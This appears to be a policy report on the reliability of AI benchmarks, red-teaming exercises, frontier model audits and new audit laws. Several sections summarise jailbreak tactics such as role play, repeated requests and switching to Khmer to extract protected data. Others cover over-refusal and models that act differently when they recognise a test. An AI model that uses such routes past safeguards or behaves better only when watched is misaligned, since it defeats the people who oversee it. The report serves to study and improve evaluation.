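Even when a benchmark's questions are sound and secret, two companies' scores may not be comparable, because the companies may run different numbers of tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and later models on all 500. OpenAI used 477, and Epoch AI uses 484.

Leaving out a few tasks can noticeably change a model's score. A model that solves 382 of 477 tasks scores 80.1 per cent. On the full 500 it would score between 76.4 and 81.0 per cent, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. That 4.6-point range is most of the six points that the best models gained in half a year.

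Companies also change test conditions between models. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a planning tool and removed it for Claude 4. It ran Claude 4 without extended reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 with it, and it averaged scores over 5 attempts for some models and 25 for others. More attempts make a score more precise without raising it on average, but extra tools or reasoning can raise it, so part of an apparent improvement between two models may come from the new conditions.

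These differences can have innocent causes, such as tasks that fail to run on a company's computers or a lack of time before a launch. But a developer that runs its own test can also choose conditions that suit its model, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether it did.

### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI could discover the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified only because it could read them. A reasonable compromise is to let a few independent reviewers read the questions and to publish them once the benchmark is retired. Secrecy is also incomplete, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there, and it doesn't stop models from behaving differently when they detect a test.

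Regularly replacing questions limits how long a leaked question can distort scores, but it means that scores from different periods can no longer be compared directly. If last year's best model scored 80 per cent on the old questions and this year's scores 70 on the new ones, the new model may be worse, or the questions may be harder. Running both models on both sets would settle this, if the older model is still available. Older models often aren't available on Arena. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of questions in English had fallen from over 80 per cent to nearly half, so the retired models had been scored on a different mix of questions.

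Fixed test conditions make companies' scores comparable, but they may be unfair to a model whose developer trained it to work with particular tools that its customers will also use. An outside evaluator could test the model in both a standard set-up and the developer's preferred one, and publish both scores. This roughly doubles the computing cost, and the increase is trivial for a short quiz but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

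Limiting submissions reduces the advantage of picking the best score. With three equally good versions instead of 27, the expected excess in the earlier example falls from 20 points to about 8. But the limit Singh and colleagues propose applies to versions tested at the same time, so a developer could still test 27 in nine rounds of three. They also suggest a limit for each model launch, which would prevent this, though small developers as well as large ones would lose useful feedback.

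A simpler way to remove the luck is to discard every vote cast before the release and calculate the published score only from later votes. The score would then be free of selection error, but a rank would take days or weeks to appear. Arena has done something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four of its rankings using only votes from that month onwards. It did not explain why. Discarding the earlier votes would not stop a developer from choosing the version that is best at pleasing voters.

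Picking the best result would do more harm under a law with a pass mark than in a ranking. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5 per cent chance of passing an evaluation by luck. A developer that can commission 27 independent evaluations of similar versions and choose which report to file has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. Requiring developers to register each evaluation in advance and file every result would expose this selection. But developers might then run fewer official evaluations and do more testing in private, and a regulator would learn nothing from those private tests.

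## Red-teaming: from public exercises to routine testing

Leaked questions should damage red-teaming less than benchmarks, because red teamers invent new questions as they go. But the results depend heavily on who the red teamers are and how long they have. Thousands of people have attacked AI models in organised public exercises, though those exercises haven't shown what share of a model's flaws the participants find. A law that made red-teaming compulsory would therefore spread a method whose ability to find flaws is largely unknown.

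### Two thousand people at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots misbehave. They worked in 50-minute sessions on eight language models from leading developers, without knowing which was which. They could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make a mistake in arithmetic or invent a law. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 claims of success. Graders accepted 2,702 of these, or 42 per cent. (The slides give 45 per cent, which doesn't match their own counts.)

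Many of the tasks had no clear right answer. In one, participants had to make a model state that some people are less valuable than others. Someone got a model to rank doctors above other professions, and the experts there disagreed about whether this was a failure (CyberScoop, *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*). The organisers had already met this problem at a trial event at Howard University, where they needed about one grader for every five participants and concluded that one person's verdict was not enough for a final grade (AI Village, *Generative Red Team Recap*). In Las Vegas, seven judges scored the submissions (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*), which would be about 900 each even if each submission was judged only once.

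The organisers published their conclusions in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary. The most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Participants asked for stories or role play, or spoke with authority about a subject until the model agreed with them. The organisers inferred that people with no bad intentions might steer a model into telling them what they want to hear. This finding is useful and doesn't depend on any success rate.

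The exercise could not show which model was safest, because the data did not identify the developers and the systems were not equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection.

The main lesson AI Village drew was that a red-teaming exercise of this size, across several companies, "is possible", which is a fair description of the result. The organisers had no list of known flaws to check the findings against, so the participants might have found most of the models' weaknesses or only a few.

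The 2024 event was narrower. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people examined a single open model and could win money by showing that its documentation needed correcting. The judges could check each report against that documentation, but they still kept the scoring crude, partly because the organisers feared being "swamped with submissions" (AI Village's *Rubric*).

### The pilots in America and Singapore

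The NIST pilot, in which evaluators disagreed about how risky the same application was, combined red-teaming with two other methods. In model testing, staff sent each application a fixed list of prompts, three for the television scenario and eight for a meal planner. In field testing, people used the applications for everyday purposes. Annotators then assessed 508 of the resulting dialogues.

The three methods gave quite different risk scores. For one travel planner, NIST (2025) reports a score of 0.72 out of 10 from model testing and 2.88 from red-teaming. For one meal planner, model testing gave the higher score, 6.30 against 3.39. In all three examples NIST published, the application's overall score equals the highest of its three scores. Using the highest score is cautious, but if that is the general rule, adding a method can raise the overall score and never lower it. An application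 tested with all three methods would then tend to look riskier than an identical one tested with only one.

The annotators' method also seems to have affected the results. NIST lists two sets of verdicts on whether an application had broken its rules, one "calibrated" (which usually means that graders first agree on a common standard) and one not. Among the clear yes-or-no verdicts, annotators found a violation in 29 per cent of the uncalibrated set and 18 per cent of the calibrated one. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration might explain only part of the gap.

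NIST showed that the three methods can be used together and that they gave different results, but not which results were right. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme behind the pilot isn't designed for oversight, reporting or certification.

A pilot in Singapore tested applications that companies were already using. The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a government agency, brought together 17 organisations, including banks, a hospital and an airport, with 16 specialist testing firms (*Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). Red-teaming was one of several techniques the firms used. Most ran a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 organisations had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, and three had trouble getting the same result twice.

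The organisers decided not to ask for the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it left the organisers unable to measure how many flaws the testers found or whether anyone fixed them. The pilot did show that companies and outside testers could agree on what to test and finish the work in a few weeks.

A follow-on scheme in Singapore has since supported tests of 30 applications, and in May 2026 the government announced an accreditation programme for AI testers (AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026)). Accreditation would be better evidence of a tester's skill if applicants had to find flaws planted in a test system.

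### Why two red teams get different results

Skill makes a large difference to red-teaming results. In a contest described in HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, about a third of the participants solved every task, while many solved very few. At DEF CON, graders accepted 81 per cent of the top three contestants' submissions, about twice the overall rate. Experience in ordinary hacking doesn't guarantee success. A participant with 20 years of experience in hacking contests told CyberScoop they struggled because the tasks were more like persuading a person than breaking into a computer.

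In a public red-teaming challenge in Singapore, one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get protected information out of an application in English, but the same application revealed it immediately in Khmer (IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026)). A team that tested only in English and stopped after an hour would have reported that the information was secure.

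Access affects what a team can find. In the earlier Singapore pilot, testers of a fact-checking application knew how it passed information from one step to the next, and used this to improve their attacks. Some experts can test a model without its safety guardrails, so they learn more about the model but less about the product that customers use.

Teams may also define success differently. Counting every claimed success at DEF CON would have more than doubled the total. The Singapore challenge avoided disputes by hiding a secret string in each application and counting an attack as successful only if the participant obtained it. That works for leaks, but not for deciding whether an answer is prejudiced. For such judgements, GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* uses a majority vote of three judges. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time and they err independently, the majority is right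 about 90 per cent of the time. The improvement is smaller if the judges share a misunderstanding.

The decision about when to stop can distort a result. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and every team stops at its first success. A team that succeeds on its second attempt reports a rate of 50 per cent, and one that succeeds on its twentieth reports 5 per cent. The average of the reported rates would be about 26 per cent, because teams that succeed early report such high rates.

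*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, including the one at DEF CON, and found no common approach to goals, team members, resources or reporting. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six. The comparison relied on public reports, so the companies may have had more consistent procedures in private, but an outside reader still could not have compared the results.

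### How many attempts are enough

If a failure occurs with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 26 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. A test with a few hundred cases, as was typical in the Singapore pilot, would usually miss it.

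Testers can easily underestimate how many prompts they need. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of one of the testing firms wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. The formula gives only 63 per cent for that many prompts, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000.

The same reasoning limits what a team can conclude from a clean result. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, all 300 would fail about one time in twenty.

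Real attempts are not independent, which usually makes a clean result even weaker evidence. A red teamer who thinks of an approach will often try it again with different wording. Suppose 30 people each try ten variations of a different idea, and the variations of each idea all succeed or all fail. The team has then tested only 30 ideas in 300 attempts. If all of them fail, up to about 10 per cent of the ideas that such people might think of could still work. Even 3,000 more attempts would not reveal the weakness found in Singapore if nobody on the team speaks Khmer.

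Dependence between attempts can also help, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and may find a rare failure much sooner than random attempts would. But the formula then can't convert the number of attempts into a failure rate.

### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is meant to show how often attacks work, and developers and researchers use it to argue that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons are sound only if both rates accurately measure the same thing.

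Published comparisons don't always meet this standard. One study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own attack method and 31 per cent for a rival. It generated 392 replies to each harmful request with its own method and counted the most promising one, but generated only one reply per request with the rival. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

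Simply repeating a harmful request can be an effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with settings that made its replies vary widely. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful attack. In another study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods reached 88 per cent on the same model, though that study used a different judge.

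Under a mandate, a developer could use this arithmetic to its advantage. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the developer can truthfully report a rate of 1 per cent, although an attacker who tried 392 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. The rules would have to state how many times each attack is tried.

Errors by the judge can also make equally safe systems look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the judge's sensitivity and FPR its false-alarm rate. The rate the judge will report on average is

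TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. Yet the reported success rate is 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. On the first, the judge recognises 76 per cent of successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 90 and 30 per cent.

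Researchers had already seen this problem in practice. Two automated judges often mistook a harmless kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges may also favour answers from their own model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system, which researchers seldom do.

The requests may be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten political requests that one study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules. Only one was clearly forbidden, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would have looked much less safe than it was.

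None of this undermines red-teaming that looks for examples of failures rather than failure rates, because one convincing example proves that a dangerous failure is possible, however many attempts it took to find.

A large contest can provide a fairer comparison because the same crowd attacks every model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the number of successes differed sharply. If a law had required models to withstand every attack, all 13 would have failed, and the result would have hidden those differences. Contestants may still have skewed the comparison by putting more effort into the models they expected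 to break.

### Experts, crowds and software

Experts cost the most per attempt, but they are probably the best at finding new kinds of failure. They can follow an odd answer for days and recognise a danger that a layperson would miss. Feffer and colleagues found that subject experts explored risks in more detail than crowds did. Their work is hard to repeat because another team would notice different things. It also relies on a small group of specialists whom developers want for their own safety teams.

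Red-teaming by crowds can be very cheap. In a month-long challenge in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than three dollars per success, though computing and grading cost extra. A crowd also brings languages and experiences that no small team has.

But people competing under a time limit tend to choose easy targets. At DEF CON, participants held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and only 414 about inconsistencies between languages, which the organisers had rated an expert task. Feffer and colleagues saw the same tendency in other exercises and warned that harder risks might go completely untested. Organisers can reduce the problem by adjusting each task's points according to how often people solve it, as Singapore did in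 2026.

Automated red-teaming uses one AI model to attack another, often with a third model as the judge. It can make 3,000 attempts overnight and repeat them after every update, although the same prompt may get a different reply each time. It thoroughly covers the risks its designers specify but may miss others entirely. Feffer and colleagues found that automated judges of offensive language had learned from existing collections of examples, which contained only certain kinds of offence. Models have since become much more capable, so they can probably invent more attacks of their own now.

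Many developers combine software with people. The British company Faculty built a system that generates questions about biological threats, holds the conversations and ranks them for experts to review. Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* presents the system as a way to save experts' time, not replace them. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used AI judges and checked them extensively against human reviewers. A firm on a tight budget might cut these checks, and its automated scores would look just as precise.

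Reusing saved attacks also takes little work, but the results depend on which models the attacks were developed on. In the contest that CAISI analysed, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but not the other way round. A collection developed on less robust models would therefore make a robust model look safer than it is. Developers could also train their models on the saved attacks, as they can with leaked benchmark questions.

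### A fixed budget and a compulsory template

Much red-teaming is already routine. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's own team tested more than 100 of the company's products. In a much smaller exercise, five employees of the research organisation NORC tested a health assistant for people who care for older relatives, although NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) defines red-teaming as work by "independent evaluators". Either exercise could satisfy a vaguely worded legal duty to red-team.

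A regulator could fix this with a template that lists what every team must test. Expert red-teaming would suffer most, especially on a fixed budget. Suppose a developer pays for 80 hours of work and the required tests take 70. That leaves the experts ten hours to follow up anything unexpected, which is what they do best. Crowd red-teaming would suffer less because crowds already work on set tasks, though a small budget would limit the grading. Automated testing would hardly suffer at first, but it would get worse as developers learned which attacks to expect.

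A template can also leave out the risks that matter most for a particular product. Singapore's voluntary guide for testers began with four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack (AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*). Yet one of the main concerns among companies in the pilot was breaking their industry's rules, such as those on investment advice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice already focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. A compulsory list of such flaws could make that narrow focus permanent.

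It would be better to standardise what red teams report than which attacks they try. A list of questions from Feffer and colleagues could serve as a starting point. It covers the version of the model, the risks under study, the team's expertise, time and access, and who must fix the problems the team finds. A regulator could add the number of attempts, the number of distinct approaches and the reason the team stopped. Answering these questions would take a few hours and would not restrict what the team tried.

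Because of this freedom, a developer could hire a weak team and truthfully report that it found nothing. A short set of common tests would make results easier to compare, and a few planted flaws would show whether the team was competent. The rest of the budget, perhaps half, could then go to open-ended work. Feffer and colleagues cite two earlier writers on red-teaming, who warn that it "is not an audit" and that people may share less about weaknesses if others treat it as one. A regulator could lessen that risk by penalising developers for leaving serious flaws unrepaired rather than for the number of flaws their red teams report.

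## Tests of frontier models: from voluntary trials to legal duty

So far, outside evaluators, including red teams, have tested frontier models mostly with the developer's permission and on its terms. These voluntary trials show that skilled evaluators can find dangerous abilities within days, but they provide much less evidence about audits of a reluctant company. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine developers who neglect their testing duties. Neither law appears to have produced a public audit or verdict yet. Models also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, which could become a bigger problem as testing becomes routine.

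### A hacking test by the British government

In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one of the most demanding voluntary trials, testing whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The institute had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks but left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way in.

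The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI provided GPT-6.2 Astra for testing before its release, without the safeguards that normally limit its help with hacking. In four days of tests, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

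Because the safeguards were off, a model's failure could not have been a refusal, but the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up error by the institute also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where a human attacker would be after first getting into the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from the outside. The network also had no security staff watching for attacks, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection.

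More attempts would not have corrected the mistake, because every attempt had the same head start. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the result, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty. The comparison between models is probably sound, since all three presumably benefited from the error and the oldest still failed.

The institute disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately. It had expert partners and months to prepare, so less experienced auditors will probably make such mistakes more often. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because a model with too little access might fail and look safe. A developer and its auditor may both be happy to accept that result without the scrutiny people tend to give an alarming one. CyberScoop reported that the institute's design choices in an earlier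 cyber test had partly enabled unanticipated malicious actions by models.

The institute published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The findings supported OpenAI's decision to place the model in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". OpenAI told the Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards for the public version and checked more carefully who could get broader access. It might have done this without the institute, so although the evaluators detected a dangerous ability, the trial doesn't show that their work made the released model safer.

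### METR's reviews and an exchange between rivals

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 in the weeks before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read some of the model's written reasoning and gave assurances about how it had trained and tested the model. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours, although the true task length could plausibly have been anywhere from one to four and a half hours. It concluded that the model was unlikely to pose the kinds of catastrophic risk it had examined.

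METR had no way to verify all of OpenAI's assurances. METR also reported that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because the company had shared confidential information. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the conclusions, but readers cannot check any earlier draft.

A later METR investigation depended on OpenAI in another way. In 2026 METR examined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, in which OpenAI's models had taken part. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free. METR investigated using a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. If models in a family share blind spots, that model could miss the behaviour under investigation. An auditor could use another developer's model instead, but only if the audited company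 were willing to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests and published their findings that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more questions but also got more wrong.

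A rival has skilled staff and no financial reason to flatter the company it tests. But it has a reason to find fault, and it may soften its criticism if its own models will be tested next. The two companies also tested models that were already on sale, so the findings could not delay a release. A law could not easily make such exchanges routine, because a thorough audit would give each company access to its competitor's secrets.

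In all of these trials, the developer decided what the evaluators could see. The British institute got a model without safeguards, METR got some written reasoning, and the two rivals got each other's public products. None of the evaluators had a legal right to anything the developer wanted to keep private.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that would make such differences clear. Each level indicates how much confidence a reader can have in an audit, which depends mainly on how much the auditor had to take on trust. The levels don't measure how safe a model is, so a dangerous model can have a higher-level audit than a safe one.

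For example, a developer might promise not to release any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. At level 1, the auditor might test the model and read some private documents, but would have to trust the company's statement that customers would get the same version. At level 2, the auditor would also interview staff, read the records of the release decision and look for risks elsewhere in the company, such as a more capable model that only employees use. At level 3, the auditor would rely on fewer of the company's statements and might check independently that those records were complete. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, including a hidden model.

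Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They want companies and governments to pay for research and early trials to make levels 3 and 4 feasible. The highest level is so difficult because, while an auditor can confirm that a company has a particular document, proving that it has no secret model would require accounting for everything its computers do.

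An accurate audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, would get a thorough review at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor whatever changes fastest.

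OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt on Zero Energy. By November, the company had two models that succeeded every time. If an annual audit had tested only the July model, its finding on hacking would have been out of date within four months.

### The new laws

Illinois is the only one of the four jurisdictions below that requires a yearly outside audit of frontier developers.

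| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly independent audit, safety framework and incident reports | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that evaluate or audit AI | Standards for evaluators and a register of auditors | SB 813 from January 2027; certification of evaluators by January 2028 | None for a developer that goes without an audit |
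| Virginia HB 797 | No developer or auditor yet | A study of how to license auditors | Possible bill in early 2027 | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Technical documents; tests and risk management for the most powerful models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

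The Illinois law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it covers "catastrophic risk". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Biased hiring software would therefore fall outside the law, however many people it harmed.

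Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages these risks. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Developers must give the auditor access to unredacted materials and cannot tie the auditor's pay to the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). METR had no such right of access when it reviewed GPT-5. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must send a copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general and publish a redacted version with a summary.

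The audit mainly checks compliance, so it may reveal less about a model than the British institute's test did. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for hacking ability on three networks, while another promises only to "consider" cyber risks. If the first tests on only two networks, its auditor must report a deviation, but the second could keep its promise without testing anything. The law limits such vagueness by listing subjects that every framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities. Developers will still have some freedom to set themselves easy goals, as some American agencies did when Congress made them report on their own performance.

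The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors developed such standards over generations, but people who test frontier models still disagree about basic methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend remains notoriously difficult. Two competent auditors could therefore use quite different methods and both claim to follow best practice.

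California may eventually supply some of the missing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law requires a state agency to convene working groups on safety standards and to set requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of "independent verification organizations". The agency must certify such organisations by 1 January 2028, the same day the Illinois audits begin. The first auditors in Illinois will therefore have little or no experience of California's standards to draw on.

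SB 813's framework is voluntary, according to a California Senate press release from the bill's author. Access presumably still depends on what a developer agrees to, so the bill is closer to an official system for organising pilots than to a mandate. AB 1405 is stricter, but its duties fall on auditors. It creates a state register with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It also bans anyone unregistered from offering or carrying out an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. This could keep out incompetent firms, but it could also shrink an already small supply of auditors.

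Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a bill. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia to consider a bill in early 2027.

The European rules cover more developers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code.

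The Act does not require a yearly outside audit, but a voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluators. The code makes exceptions when a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators could lead to fewer outside tests in Europe. In Illinois, where every covered developer must hire an evaluator, a shortage is more likely to lead to worse tests.

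The penalties also differ. For a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the largest Illinois fine for a first violation would be $1 million, while the European maximum would be $300 million. A developer that expected a damaging audit might find it cheaper to pay the Illinois fine than to comply, though the bad publicity could cost it more than the fine.

Other plans have not become law. They include a federal bill that OpenAI backs and a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed evaluators inside AI companies. Embedded evaluators could see a new model as soon as the developer's own staff did, which would help keep audits up to date. But people who work beside a company's engineers every day may become reluctant to embarrass them, so the evaluators would need an outside employer and probably regular reassignment.

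### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before regulators, found the office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects developers to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it find problems that developers leave out of their answers.

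These requests show that the office has begun to use its powers, but not whether the answers are accurate or whether any developer has changed a model as a result. The office does not appear to have announced any fines or published any findings about a particular model.

The AI Office is also working out what makes a good outside evaluator. In July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should know the subject, have the right testing skills and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts raised some concerns, and the office says its views may change. A firm could score well on all these criteria and still set up a test incorrectly, because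 the criteria don't assess its work.

It is too early to judge the American audits, because Illinois's first public reports cannot appear before 2028. The state's House of Representatives passed the law 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but the audits may still face a federal challenge because the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks under an earlier law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, calls that law a critical first step but concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

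Illinois still has time for a pilot. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can fix any problems first. That makes sense for each company, and if developers also gave the state the results, including the problems they later fixed, officials would have a baseline for 2028. Without one, a clean report in the first year could mean that the developer had always complied, that it had fixed its problems in time, or that the auditor had missed something.

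### Models that recognise a test

Legal access to a model may not be enough if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests (Fortune, 2025). *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that in other tests of its behaviour, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 10 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. Apollo saw this so often in early versions of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developer's intentions) without substantial further experiments.

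No law required Apollo to reach a verdict, so it could report that its results were inconclusive. Auditors in Illinois must state whether a developer has substantially complied, so they may feel pressure to give a clear answer when the evidence does not support one. Regulators should accept "inconclusive" as a finding.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, the Microsoft study *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* identified patterns of activity associated with test awareness in several open models, then strengthened or weakened those patterns while the models worked. This significantly changed how safely the models behaved, and the effect differed from model to model. Altering the patterns directly gives better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would, but the patterns might also carry related information,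 such as whether a request seems realistic.

A model doesn't always look safer when it recognizes a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined the written reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on a set of safety test questions. Sometimes the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It was more likely to comply when it reasoned the first way, with gaps of 24 to 46 percentage points. An auditor therefore cannot correct a score by assuming that every model behaves better in a test.

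A model may also respond to who the evaluator seems to be. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that kept the tasks the same and varied the apparent user. The researchers presented Claude models with 280 user identities, using details such as a name, an email address and an employer. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and another quarter had the same employers but invented names. The rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models had to predict their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate whether they could solve a hard problem, grade an answer and respond to a request that might be harmful.

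The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would do what they had predicted and 1.5 points less confident about hard problems. They also gave grades that were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Their average refusal rate for borderline requests did not change.

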